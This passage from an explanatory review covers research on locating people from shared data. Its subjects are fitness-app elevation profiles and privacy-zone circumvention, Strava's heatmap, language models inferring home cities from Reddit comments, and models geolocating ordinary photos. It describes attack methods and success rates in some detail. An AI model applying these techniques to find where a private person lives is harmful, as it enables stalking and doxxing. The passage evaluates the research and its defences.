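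The known-history figures change little. With two regions, the formula gives the same number for accuracy and recall, so the figure remains 98.5 per cent. With four regions, it would fall from 95.8 per cent to about 92 per cent.

The ten-city test assumes that the attacker has already narrowed the possibilities to ten cities. A real profile could come from anywhere, and a classifier trained on these ten would still assign it to one of them. Even a classifier with a perfect score on the test would supply only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, about a third of the information needed to pick out a city the size of Melbourne from the whole world.

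### The journal version

In *Learning Location From Shared Elevation Profiles in Fitness Apps*, a journal paper of January 2024, Meteriz-Yildiran, Yildiran and colleagues tested more classifiers on the same data. The best result in the known-history test is now 99.9 per cent with two regions and 99.8 per cent with all four. Both come from a neural network that is good at finding recurring patterns, and the volunteer's repeated routes contain many of them.

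For the ten cities, the best result rose to 95.4 per cent. It came from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, working directly on the heights without turning them into text. The researchers attribute its success to the cities' different ranges of height. If this accuracy was calculated in the same way as before, the method matched about 77 per cent of profiles to the right city, a modest improvement on 70 per cent.

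The paper does not give recall for these tests, and its accuracy figures seem to mix two measures. One type of network scores 12.6 per cent on ten cities, close to the 10 per cent that random guessing would get on the ordinary measure. That score would be impossible on the measure that credits "not this city" answers, where the minimum is 80 per cent. But the accuracy of several other methods in the same table rises with the number of cities, which suggests the second measure. Comparing the columns is therefore risky.

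The pattern-finding network was 76.6 per cent accurate on the six parts of New York, and its scores elsewhere suggest that this is typical. If so, elevation profiles reveal much more about a New Yorker's borough than the earlier image model's results suggested. But the same type of network correctly placed at most 44 per cent of profiles among the ten cities, which differ far more in height than the boroughs do. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, and the borough result needs to be replicated on new data. The 99.5 per cent reported for Miami calls for even more caution, because one of its three areas had only 18 profiles and the researchers cut the other two to the same size.

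Meteriz-Yildiran and colleagues also tested a defence that adds random error to a tenth of the height data. It reduced accuracy in the known-history test with two regions from 95 to 72 per cent, where chance is 50. The error also distorts the total climb, which is one of the main things athletes want to show. An app could instead publish only rounded totals. This works similarly to k-anonymity, because many routes share the same rounded climb, but athletes would lose the graph that shows friends where the steep part came.

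### What a general-purpose model would lack

All the classifiers in these studies learned one narrow task from labelled examples. They had roughly 80 height curves per city in the ten-city test and hundreds per city in tests with fewer cities. A general-purpose model looking at a screenshot of a workout would have no such examples and would have to rely on general knowledge about places, such as that Colorado Springs is high up. This might be enough to distinguish some of the ten cities using only the numbers on the height axis. It would help much less within New York, where most of the heights in the data lie between 13 and 95 feet and few people have written about the rise and fall of a particular street.

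Unlike the classifiers, a general-purpose model is not limited to ten answers and can read the rest of the screenshot. A title such as "loop before the ferry", a date or a temperature may narrow the possibilities more than the elevation curve does. A test on complete screenshots would therefore have to distinguish between what the model inferred from the curve and what it inferred from the surrounding text.

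An agent (a general-purpose model that can search the web and use tools over many steps without help) could make up for some of what is missing. Map data with heights are public, and an agent that can write and run programs could in principle train its own classifier. The 2020 studies took a research team considerable effort. If that effort falls, more people may try, which would raise the probability of an attempt, one of the two probabilities multiplied in the formula for risk. Better access to the data would not remove the other limits, however, such as the difficulty any method has in telling apart two flat routes at the same height.

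### Why hiding the start fails over many runs

Most people who share workouts leave the map visible and at most hide the part near their home. In the simplest version of a privacy zone, the app hides everything inside a circle centred on the home, so the visible route begins where the runner leaves the circle. A single run reveals little, since the home could lie in many directions from that point. But people set off in different directions on different days, and each run adds another point on the edge of the same circle. Three points are enough to determine the circle, and so to locate the home at its centre. This is consistent with the prediction that the information disclosed by repeated releases adds up.

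To see how often this happens, Hassan and colleagues collected about 21 million public Strava activities from May 2016, recorded by nearly 3 million people. About 432,000 of them had at least one activity with a hidden section. The method found a likely protected location for 84 per cent of users with a privacy zone, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this includes people with only one such activity. Among the 283,920 users with at least three such activities, it found one for 95.1 per cent.

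These percentages show how often the method produced an answer, which for regular users was 95.1 per cent. The researchers could not check whether those answers were right, because they did not know where the users had really placed their zones, so they tested the method on artificial zones. They looked for places where people who had not hidden anything repeatedly started or finished, drew a circle around each place, removed the part of the route inside it and tried to recover the centre. This worked for 96.6 per cent of about 2.5 million people, and almost all the failures came from people with too few activities. Most of the locations found for real zones were probably also right.

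The number of activities best predicted whether the method found a user's location. Users it located averaged 6.2 activities in the month, compared with 4.6 for the others. Someone who had used the app for several years would have been far more exposed than these users were with one month of data.

In tests on artificial zones, increasing the circle's radius from an eighth of a mile to five eighths reduced the attack's success rate from 99 to 46 per cent, mostly because the larger circles hid entire workouts. At the largest size, most activities disappeared. Ending the visible route at a slightly different point each time worked better. With a quarter-mile zone, removing up to 40 extra metres at random reduced the success rate from 96 to 32 per cent.

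Hassan and colleagues also tried moving the circle so that the home was no longer at its centre. This defeats the simple geometry, but the direction in which people run when they reach the edge still provides some information about where the home is. A crude method using that direction came within 50 metres of the home in 36 to 45 per cent of cases. A random guess inside the circle would do so in 6 per cent of cases for the smallest circles and 0.25 per cent for the largest.

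All three companies made changes after the researchers contacted them. Strava began to shift the circle away from the protected location and limited the bulk collection of activities. Garmin Connect randomised where it cut off each route and let users drag the centre of the zone away from their house. Map My Tracks said it had also started shifting its zones, but would not discuss the details.

*Users Can Deduce Sensitive Locations Protected by Privacy Zones* (Mink, Yuile and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary people could work out places protected by the older design by looking at the maps, without a computer program. They found up to 68 per cent of these places, according to *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away* (Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022).

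### The distance inside the zone

Dhondt and colleagues at the University of Leuven in Belgium showed that shifting the circle had not solved the problem. The apps hid part of the route but still counted it in the distance. If a run is 5 kilometres long and the map shows only 4.7, the other 300 metres lie inside the zone. On Strava, the distance scale of the elevation profile even showed how much of the hidden distance came before the visible part began, which helped to reveal where people started.

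A distance of 300 metres still leaves many possible starting points. Streets reduce the number, because runners mostly follow them. Runs that leave the zone in other directions reduce it further, because the starting point has to be the right distance from every exit. The method selects the place that best fits all the runs, so it can tolerate GPS errors and people who start recording halfway down the street.

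The Leuven group collected 1.4 million activities from 4,000 Strava users, of whom 461 had a privacy zone. Like Hassan and colleagues, they measured success on artificial zones, which they created at 4,689 places where users who had not hidden their routes often started or finished. The success rate was up to 85 per cent for zones with a 200-metre radius, but fell to 55 per cent at one kilometre and 39 per cent at 1,600 metres, the largest radius Strava offered.

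The researchers ran the method 1,000 times on random resamples of each person's activities and counted a success if any of the answers fell within about 23 metres of the true location. For the smallest zones, the result was typically ten closely spaced points on the street map, not a single address. This is still a severe loss of protection, because it rules out about 92 per cent of the possible places in the zone. The sample somewhat favours the method, because it includes only places where at least 15 activities started or finished. The researchers found no such place for 37 per cent of the users.

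These results also refine the idea that each release adds to what is disclosed. More runs helped the method only slightly, and much less than runs in a greater variety of directions. A user who leaves home by three different streets gives away more in a few runs than one who runs down the same road fifty times, because those fifty runs mostly repeat the same information. Dense street networks made the method less accurate because they put more places at the right distances and gave runners more ways to take a detour.

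The possible defences show why a custodian must consider all its releases together. Adding a new random error to the distance of every run did not reduce the success rate, because the errors averaged out over many runs. Creating a new zone for the same home could help the attacker by providing a new set of exits. Even moderate rounding of the distances reduced the success rate considerably. Rounding to about the nearest 500 metres stopped the method from working at all, but few runners would accept such coarse distances in an app they use to measure small improvements.

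Of the six apps with privacy zones that the group examined, only Relive was not vulnerable. It removed the hidden part from the record, so its users got no credit for that distance. Strava had by then added an option to hide a chosen length at the start and end of every activity, wherever it took place, but Dhondt and colleagues point out that this does not help if the distances are still available. The researchers sent their findings to the companies. According to SoS-VO's *Popular Fitness Apps Leak Location Data Even When Users Set Privacy Zones*, they later reported that the problem remained largely unresolved.

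### Strava's heatmap

Strava also publishes a heatmap, which combines its users' activities into one map without names and shows popular routes as bright lines. It is the closest thing in this field to a census table, since it releases totals instead of individual records. It also shares a census table's weakness, because a line on a remote road may represent only one person, while a line in a busy park may represent thousands.

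The weakness became widely known in January 2018, when a student in Australia noticed that the map showed military bases. Around some of them, hardly anyone except the personnel used Strava, so their running routes stood out against a dark background. This could happen even if no individual's record was identifiable, because the soldiers ran in the same place and adding more of them to the total only made the lines brighter. Hassan and colleagues found only a few users at three such sites in their own data. Privacy zones were used by just one of 7 people at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, one of 8 at Pine Gap in Australia and one of 13 at Kandahar airfield in Afghanistan.

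Childs, Nolting and Das (2023), in *Heat Marks the Spot*, asked whether the heatmap also exposes private homes. They used image analysis to find 143,799 points in Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina where a line left the road and ended at a house. They then compared these points with the addresses of 11,165 Strava users whom they had matched to voter lists, the same type of source Sweeney used to put names to hospital records. Of these users, 31.7 per cent lived within 100 metres of one of the points, as did 37.5 per cent of those with at least the average number of activities (308).

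The researchers do not report how often a randomly chosen home would match by chance, so it is unclear how much of this the heatmap reveals. Circles of 100 metres around all the points would cover only about 1 per cent of the land in the three states, but a randomly chosen home would fall inside one much more often than that, because runners and houses are both concentrated in towns. Some of the matches must be coincidences, such as a user whose next-door neighbour runs every day. The researchers checked 20 matches by hand and found a clear trace leading to the home in 17, which is reassuring for their method, although the sample is small.

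A match also does not show which of the points in a town belongs to a particular person, so an attacker would get a list of candidates. In 262 of the 638 towns in the study, the list would have no more than 20 entries, and for an average user there would be a 62.5 per cent chance that the right home was not on it. The risk is highest for very active people in places where few others use the app, just as people in small groups are easier to identify in census tables.

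Someone could use a privacy zone to hide their home from every other Strava user and still contribute a line to the public heatmap that ended at their front door. Childs and colleagues quote an August 2022 Strava announcement that data from hidden zones "will now be used in de-identified aggregated data" if the user shared the activity with followers or with everyone. The heatmap could also include activities from people with private profiles, unless they had separately opted out of the heatmap.

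Childs and colleagues suggest that Strava remove the short stretches between houses and roads, or apply users' privacy zones to the heatmap as well. They also recommend showing a path only if a minimum number of people have used it, much like the Census Bureau's rule for its 1970 tables. This would protect a lone runner on a country road, but it would not have hidden the military bases, where more than enough people ran the same routes.

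## Comments and posts: guessing a home city from text

A forum comment can imply where its writer lives even though it contains no distance or elevation profile, and no app offers a privacy zone for such clues. In 2023, Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked whether general-purpose models could use these comments to work out where people live. The hook-turn comment is one of their published examples, all of which they invented to resemble real posts without exposing anyone. Their main experiment used real posts.

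### The Reddit experiment

The researchers started with more than a billion Reddit comments posted between 2012 and early 2016. They kept only those from 381 of Reddit's forums, called subreddits, where people seemed likely to reveal something personal. Many of these subreddits were about a single place, such as Houston or Melbourne. This left about 1.6 million users, from whom the researchers sampled 520 at random, with 5,814 comments between them.

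Two members of the team read the profiles and noted what they could conclude about eight attributes: location, place of birth, age, sex, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They rated how certain they were of each conclusion and how hard it was to reach. They could see the names of the subreddits and, in the hardest cases, search the web. They found a location for 251 of the 520 users. Of these, 73 had stated it outright, and 49 had left clues obscure enough to require a web search.

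The labellers never asked the users where they lived, so the labels record only what careful readers concluded. The two labellers both labelled a quarter of the data, and they agreed on 222 of the 246 conclusions that both were reasonably certain of. The labels are consistent, but they can still be wrong. If someone kept writing about Boston after moving away, the labellers and the model might all answer "Boston", and the test would count the model's answer as correct.

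The team then gave nine models the comments and their dates, without usernames or subreddit names. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5 per cent of the 1,066 labels that the labellers were at least "quite certain" of, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2 per cent. Its first guess for location was right for 86.2 per cent of users, or about 200 of 232. It scored higher on sex (97.8 per cent), but that had only two possible answers, while the location could be anywhere in the world. Its lowest score was 62.5 per cent, for income. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51 per cent of all labels right, and the largest got 66 per cent.

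The models do not seem to have memorized the users from their training text. When the researchers gave several models the beginnings of 720 longer comments, the models could reproduce little except well-known links, jokes and quotations. The location result therefore supports the prediction that removing names does little to hide an attribute that the remaining content reveals.

GPT-4's score of 86 per cent includes guesses that may not have identified the user's home city. A label could be a state or a country if the comments supported nothing narrower, and any guess inside the labelled area counted as correct. The score also leaves out everyone for whom the labellers found no location or were too unsure of it, so it does not apply to Reddit users in general. The 200 or so correct guesses amount to 38 per cent of the 520 users, which would also have been the model's precision if it had named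 a place for all 520 and all its other guesses had been wrong. Some of those other guesses would probably have been right, but the experiment did not measure how many.

Someone who often posts in the Melbourne subreddit has already given other users a strong hint about where they live, so the baseline for Melbourne is high before anyone studies their wording. Withholding the subreddit names made the experiment a better test of what a model can do with text alone, but a real reader can see which forum a comment is in, so the experiment is a worse measure of how much that reader would gain.

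The claim that the model was about 240 times faster than people compares the labellers' 112 hours with GPT-4's 27.5 minutes. The claim that it was about 100 times cheaper assumes a wage of $20 an hour, at which the human work would have cost about $2,250, or $4.30 per profile, compared with about $20, or 4 cents per profile, for the model. GPT-4 handled eight profiles at once. Its speed advantage would have been nearer thirtyfold if it had taken them one at a time, though an intruder has no reason to do that. We can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-4 was as accurate as a person, because the labellers' own conclusions defined the right answers. The figures do support the prediction about cheaper attempts, since at 4 cents a profile someone could try thousands of accounts without knowing in advance which were worth the effort.

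### How a text gives away a place

The most obvious clue is a place name, but names can mislead. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) points out that a place in a post may be an origin, a destination or a point of comparison. Someone who writes that rents are "nearly as bad as London" probably does not live there. Small places can be more informative than large ones, because fewer outsiders mention them. Staab and colleagues' labelling guidelines give the example of the intersection of 22nd and Flanders, in Portland, Oregon. A reader unsure which city is meant can check whether the writer mentions the legalisation of cannabis at the right time, so the date of a comment can matter as well as its words.

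Other clues come from vocabulary and local services. In one of the invented comments, the writer complains about people who police the seats in hawker centres, and ends sentences with "la" and "leh". The labelled answer is Singapore. Another comment mentions transport fares that vary by time of day, a ticket called a "faresaver" and a trip near Stanley Park, which together indicate Vancouver. Prices can reveal a currency or the local cost of living, and posting times suggest a time zone.

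Weather usually narrows the possibilities to a region. In one simulated conversation, GPT-4 played both a chatbot trying to find out where a user lived and the user, a software engineer in Zurich who had been told not to reveal it. The engineer mentioned alpine peaks, a foot of snow on the driveway, fondue and mulled wine, and the chatbot inferred that the engineer lived in a mountainous part of Europe. Across 224 such conversations, the chatbot got the location right 60.3 per cent of the time. Since a model wrote both sides, this is weak evidence of how much real people would reveal.

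Clues that are hard for people are not always hard for models. GPT-4 did better on clues that the labellers typically had to look up, such as a local drink, than on those that needed more reasoning but no search. A model doesn't need to look up the drink if its training data described it. This makes it hard for writers to judge what is safe to mention, because they would have to know what the training data covered.

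### How clues combine

The earlier calculation for the hook-turn comment started with a 20 per cent chance of Melbourne and multiplied the odds by 50. To add more clues, we multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for each:

odds after the clues = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × …,

where L = P(clue | Melbourne) / P(clue | elsewhere in Australia).

Suppose the same person complains about getting sunshine and hail on the same afternoon, and that people in Melbourne are three times as likely to write this as other Australians. This clue alone would raise the probability of Melbourne only from 20 to 43 per cent. Added to the hook turn, it raises the probability from 93 to 97 per cent. Several weak clues can also replace a strong one. Five independent clues with a ratio of 3 multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, almost five times as much as the hook turn.

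Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent once we know the city. Suppose a third comment mentions trams, and people in Melbourne are ten times as likely as others to mention them. Melbourne has hook turns largely to keep turning cars off the tram tracks, so anyone who describes a hook turn is fairly likely to mention trams, wherever they live. We should therefore multiply by the ratio among people who have already mentioned a hook turn, which might be only 1.2. All the ratios in this table are invented.

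| Evidence so far | Ratio for the new clue | Odds on Melbourne | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile mentions Australia | – | 1:4 | 20% |
| Hook turn | 50 | 50:4 | 93% |
| Changeable weather | 3 | 150:4 | 97.4% |
| Trams, wrongly treated as independent | 10 | 1,500:4 | 99.7% |
| Trams, allowing for the hook turn | 1.2 | 180:4 | 97.8% |

The two final probabilities look similar, but the mistake makes the chance of being wrong seem eight times smaller than it is. Separately, if the writer lives in Adelaide but is working in Melbourne for six months, all the clues point to Melbourne for the same reason, and collecting more of them only makes the reader more confident in the wrong home city.

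Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, tested whether models can combine clues from different posts. They created 50 fictional users with 500 posts, including images, and planted private facts in them. Of these, 63.4 per cent could be found only by combining posts. A system that kept a list of hypotheses and checked them against further posts scored 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for a single agent. The score gives more credit for an address than for a city, and more for sensitive facts. The largest gain was on facts spread over several posts, as the prediction about harmless attributes would suggest. Because the researchers chose how to scatter the clues, the 63.4 per cent is not an estimate for real accounts.

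### What earlier systems needed

Researchers were locating social media users, usually from Twitter data, for years before they had general-purpose models. According to *GeoGNN* (2026), only 0.5 to 1 per cent of Twitter users chose to share their location, but these users gave programs examples to learn from. An early system counted how often people in each city used each word, then assigned other users to the city whose word use best matched theirs. Later systems used neural networks for the same task. *Geo-Semantic-Parsing* (2025) describes other systems that searched for "location indicative words", read the location field in people's profiles, or inferred a user's location from the known locations of friends.

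Earlier systems needed many users with known locations from every place they were meant to recognise, and some also needed data on which users were connected. A system trained on American cities could not name Melbourne. A general-purpose model needs only the text, and it can name a place without being given labelled examples from there. It can also give a reason that a reader can check, such as that hook turns are typical of Melbourne.

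Friends and profile fields are often the better source when available. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) tried to find the home state of 190,445 users of Truth Social, a US social network, and succeeded for 33.6 per cent. Profile data located 27.8 per cent and friends another 4.4 per cent, while phrases and word frequencies in posts located only about 0.4 per cent. The project used a small general-purpose model mainly to clean up place names, not to reason about each person's posts, so its results are a poor guide to what a model could extract from the text. They do show that many people already state their location in a profile.

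### Newer models and longer histories

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) compared how well models build profiles from people's posts. When the system only extracted facts, GPT-4 scored 72 per cent and GPT-5 scored 75, a gap about the size of the margin of error. Adding components to plan the work and summarise the results raised the scores to 86 and 91. These scores cover various personal attributes, not just location.

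An independent comparison did not find the same benefit from agents. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) ran this system, AutoProfiler, with GPT-4o on fictional profiles. It scored 88.3 per cent over eight attributes, including location, compared with 88.7 per cent for the simpler method of Staab and colleagues, in which a model reads everything in one pass. The scoring was generous for location, because naming the right wider area could count as a success. Newer models have since appeared, so all these results may understate what a current model can do.

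Real posting histories are also much longer than the few pages per user in the 2023 experiment. Khan and colleagues tested methods on 208 Reddit users with about 450 comments each, but only for inferring age and sex. The one-pass method failed for 7 users whose histories were too long for the model, and AutoProfiler finished processing only 144. A third method, which first organised each user's comments into a network of linked facts, finished all 208. It typically cited about 3 per cent of a person's comments as evidence.

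If the same share of comments, 3 per cent, contained a useful clue about location, and the clues were scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one in n comments would be 1 − 0.97ⁿ. That is 26 per cent for 10 comments, 78 per cent for 50 and 95 per cent for 100. Each additional comment raises the chance by less than the one before, which is the pattern predicted for repeated releases, but nobody has yet shown that location clues follow it.

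The best evidence about location in long posting histories comes from a trained classifier. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, used people's words, choice of subreddits and posting times to estimate where Reddit users lived. The classifier named the right US state for 75.4 per cent of 6,413 test users, whereas guessing California every time would be right for roughly 12 per cent of Americans. All the test users had stated their location somewhere in their posts, so they were easier to locate than most people. In the full corpus of 30 million authors, the researchers assigned a state only where the evidence was strong enough, which was the case for 5 per cent of authors.

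### Other languages

Regional vocabulary reveals a lot about where a writer is from in some other languages. *RegioZH* (2026) tests how well models understand regional varieties of Chinese. To check the test, its creators trained a simple classifier on surface features and vocabulary, and it identified the region of 94.3 per cent of the items. Most of its errors confused Singapore with mainland China or Malaysia. However, the items were chosen to be regional, and an ordinary comment about lunch might contain no regional words.

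*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) used 934 items to test whether ten models know which words people use in which country. For example, a car is usually a *coche* in Spain. A model would need this knowledge to locate a writer, but the study did not ask models to locate anyone. Correctly identifying the country would supply at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, if the countries were equally likely, compared with about 10.6 bits for a city the size of Melbourne. Vocabulary may also reveal where people grew up instead of where they live now, since a Spaniard who moves to Mexico City may keep saying *coche*.

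### Confident wrong guesses

Someone who uses a model to locate a stranger usually cannot check the answer, so it matters whether the model's stated confidence helps show when the answer is likely to be wrong. None of these studies reports how often a general-purpose model names the wrong home city with high confidence, but the evidence from related tasks is discouraging. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how six frontier models judge an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher for wrong answers.

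*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models a few facts about a user and asked them to write personalised content. Nearly half of the models' claims about the user had no basis in those facts. Models that reported fewer unsupported claims in their own output tended to make more of them. However, the study found that a single model's confidence can help rank its own claims. This is hard to reconcile with the age results and may depend on the task.

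Trained classifiers have a similar problem at fine scales. Hemmatian and colleagues found that confidence scores helped identify the more reliable guesses about world regions, but not about US states. Location guesses therefore need testing on people whose homes are known, including people who left no clues. A model that names a city for everyone can have good recall and still give an intruder many wrong cities.

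### Did the writer hide anything?

When people mention a local intersection or tram line, a model that works out where they live is arguably not revealing anything they had hidden. This is hard to dispute for the 73 Reddit users who stated their location outright. But models can also guess locations without named places. After Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names and other personal details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 to about 55 per cent. When Hemmatian and colleagues removed the names of cities, states and countries, their classifier's accuracy fell from 75.4 to 47.6 per cent. Both models kept a little under two thirds of their original accuracy. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from names the tool missed, or from subreddits about a place.

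People are also poor judges of what their words reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the US what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance. It is hard to say people chose to disclose a city if they could not tell that the text disclosed it.

Even someone who knows what a comment reveals may object to some uses of it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using a model's inferences about them than with the model's provider using them. A commuter might be happy for other drivers to recognise an intersection, but not for a stranger to collect ten years of their comments to work out where they live. The argument that the writer hid nothing is therefore more convincing when a reader learns only what the writer was plainly telling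 people than when the reader has to combine clues from many conversations.

### A small part of privacy research

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that researchers have neglected this kind of inference. They counted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Only about 77 of these (5.8 per cent) concerned inferring personal attributes from indirect evidence, a category that includes working out where photographs were taken and defending against such inference. Another 48.4 per cent concerned models leaking their training data, and 43.6 per cent concerned the exposure of what users type into them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, also think that the malicious use of models has received too little attention compared with the privacy of training data.

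The exact share is uncertain. Mireshghallah and Li used GPT-4.1 to sort the papers, and a check of 50 found that it was right 96 per cent of the time. A 4 per cent error rate could noticeably change a category that contains only 5.8 per cent of the papers. The count also excluded older statistical methods and conferences outside machine learning, language processing and security, so it would have missed much of the work on locating Twitter users. Even if the share were doubled, it would be far smaller than the share for research on training data. Many of the papers in the category also predate general-purpose models and study a narrower problem, such as what somebody could infer from the lists of numbers a program uses to represent a text.

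## Ordinary photographs: how closely models can place them

People choose the words of a comment, even if they misjudge what those words reveal, but a photo also shows whatever was behind its subject, such as a street sign, a row of trees or a neighbour's bins. General-purpose models that accept images can try to infer the photo's location from these details. Deleting the GPS coordinates that phones store in image files does not prevent this, because the model needs only the picture.

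A correct answer gives where the photographer stood, which may not be where they live. A photo of someone's own front garden reveals both, while a holiday photo may reveal nothing about their home.

### From the region to the exact spot

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a procedure they call GeoTrace, in which two models listed the clues in a photo and then narrowed the location from country to state, city and street, searching the web along the way. In one example, a photo showed a street of shops with apartments above. The architecture and road markings suggested a recent development in the United States. The signs of three retailers, Sephora, Blue Nile and Pinstripes, then led the model to a single district of Austin, Texas. The signs worked like quasi-identifiers because each chain has branches elsewhere, but few places have all three.

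Broad features of a scene mostly help a model identify the region. When Gemini-3-Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, placed a photo only roughly, it cited vegetation and climate in 75 per cent of cases each. When its guess was within a kilometre, it cited signs in 69 per cent of cases and small pieces of infrastructure in 66 per cent.

These percentages come from the model's own explanations, and a model can cite a clue that made no difference to its answer. Shi and colleagues also left out the photos that the model placed wrongly, which may have contained just as many signs. Covering a clue and asking again is a better test of whether it mattered. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tried this with a photo of a church in Suzhou, China. OpenAI's o3 named the church when its steel cross was visible, but with the cross covered it could name only the city, using the skyline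 and a broad stretch of water. In photos with several good clues, hiding one sometimes didn't stop the model from working out the location.

Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, covered up the most important text in 120 photos of Korean shopping and leisure areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro then placed 18 per cent of the photos within a kilometre of where they were taken, down from 23 per cent, and o3 placed 16 per cent, down from 17. The text helped, but both models kept at least three quarters of their accuracy without it.

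A model can place a scene on the wrong continent if the scene has only broad features. In *Mission*, Liu, Deng and colleagues report that GPT-4o placed a Brazilian rainforest in the Philippines. Another model, LLaVA, placed a Qatari desert in Egypt.

Some systems trained only for geolocation compared a photo with a large collection of photos from known places and returned the location of the closest match, so they did badly wherever the collection had few photos. Others divided the world into cells and learned to choose among them. Large cells made the answers imprecise, and small ones left too few training photos in each. The more recent GeoCLIP learned to match photos with locations directly. According to Liu and colleagues, it placed 12 per cent of photos within a kilometre and 30 per cent within 25 kilometres, compared with 21 and 42 per cent for GPT-4o without any examples or special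 training. They do not make clear which photos these figures come from, so the gap between the two systems is more informative than the percentages themselves.

### Staged photos from California

Luo and colleagues built DoxBench to test models on photos like those people post. It contains 500 photos that the researchers took with iPhones in six parts of California. They posed for more than 100 of the photos, including some selfies, and looked for backgrounds with details such as house numbers and number plates. The photos were new, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The researchers took none inside private homes, for legal and ethical reasons.

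An answer counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location, the distance that California's consumer privacy law uses to define precise geolocation. A circle of that radius covers almost exactly one square kilometre. In a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, a precise answer would narrow the location to an area with about 3,000 residents.

Seven models that reason at length before they answer averaged 11.61 per cent with one guess and 14.95 per cent with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with one guess, at 19.73 per cent, and GPT-5 did best with three, at 22.03 per cent. The 268 people the researchers recruited online could search the web but had little experience of locating photos, and they scored 6.01 per cent. The paper gives a single result for people, so the models' one-guess figures are the fairer comparison. Someone with a real motive to locate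 a photo would probably try harder than a paid volunteer.

The average is hard to interpret because it counts refusals as misses. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a usable answer for only 9 per cent of the photos. GPT-4o, which was not among the seven, answered for 13 per cent, and nearly half of those answers were precise. Its recall was 6 per cent, about the same as the human volunteers', but its precision was far higher because the volunteers almost always gave an answer. GPT-4o may have answered mainly when the photo was easy.

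Photos of homes were harder to place than photos of people elsewhere. With one guess, the models were 11 percentage points less accurate on photos of homes and gardens without a recognisable person, and another 3 points less accurate on photos of people at home, which Luo and colleagues regard as the most sensitive. The hardest were 46 photos whose main clues were in reflections, for instance on a car. The models placed 3.5 per cent of these precisely. The photos imitate the case of Ena Matsuoka, a Japanese singer whose stalker found her address with the help of a reflection in her eyes.

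The better models almost always named the right metropolitan area when they answered, but they were much worse at placing photos within it. With three guesses, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right census tract (roughly a neighbourhood) for 22 per cent of the photos and the right census block for 8 per cent.

### DoxBench's measure of information

Luo and colleagues also combined the models' willingness to answer and their accuracy into a single score:

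score = 100 × [H(v) + v × log₂(A / (π × m × d))].

Here v is the share of photos for which the model gives a usable answer, A is the Earth's land area (148 million square kilometres), and m and d are the median and mean errors in kilometres. H(v) = −v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v) has a maximum of one bit, when the model gives a usable answer for half the photos. The logarithm is the number of times one would have to halve the Earth's land to reach a circle whose size reflects the model's typical error.

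For example, GPT-5 answered for 78.4 per cent of the photos, with a median error of 4.35 kilometres and a mean of 11.26. The circle has an area of about 154 square kilometres, which gives 19.9 bits. Multiplying by 0.784 and adding 0.75 for H(v) gives 16.3 bits.

The researchers multiply their results by 100 to make them easier to compare, so GPT-5's published score of 1,633.87 "bits" is really about 16.3 bits. The reasoning models averaged 1,419, or about 14.2 bits, excluding the two Claude models that seldom answered. The volunteers scored 1,310, or 13.1 bits. The difference is about one bit, which means the models narrowed the location to an area roughly half the size of the one the volunteers reached.

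Even after this correction, the scores are probably too high. H(v) is only an upper limit on what someone can learn from whether a model answers. A model that refused half the photos at random would gain one bit, although its refusals would reveal nothing about location. The researchers also seem to have removed unusually large errors before calculating distances.

The number of bits also depends on what the reader already knows. The answer "California" would be worth about 8.5 bits on this measure, but nothing to a reader who already knew which state the person lived in. These bits measure land rather than people, so they cannot be compared with the 33 bits needed to single out one person in the world. At 3,000 people per square kilometre, GPT-5's circle would contain about 460,000 people. Narrowing 8 billion people down to that group takes about 14 bits, while narrowing the world's land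 down to the circle takes about 20.

### Ordinary photos from around the world

The benchmark that Shi and colleagues published in October 2026 covers much more of the world. Its 525 outdoor photos show natural, urban and residential scenes as well as people. They come from six regions, although 199 are from North America and only 39 from Africa. The researchers used an image-recognition program to remove photos of famous landmarks, then checked the rest by hand for anything else that directly revealed the location. They allowed ordinary shop signs, as the photo from Austin shows.

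| Result with GeoTrace | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km | 16.95% | 25.71% |
| Within 25 km | 48.38% | 58.48% |
| Within 200 km | 66.86% | 78.86% |
| Median error | 28.9 km | 9.2 km |
| Mean error | 1,321 km | 521 km |

The mean errors are much larger than the medians because a minority of answers were on the wrong side of a country or an ocean. A user who sees only one answer may not be able to tell whether it is one of these. Placing a photograph within a kilometre is also easier than meeting DoxBench's target, because the circle is about three times as large.

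When the researchers simply asked GPT-5-mini for the location, it came within a kilometre for 7.6 per cent of the photos, less than half its score with GeoTrace. A test that asks a model one plain question may therefore greatly underestimate what a more patient user could find. Both models are the cheaper versions in their families, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the best current models can probably do better.

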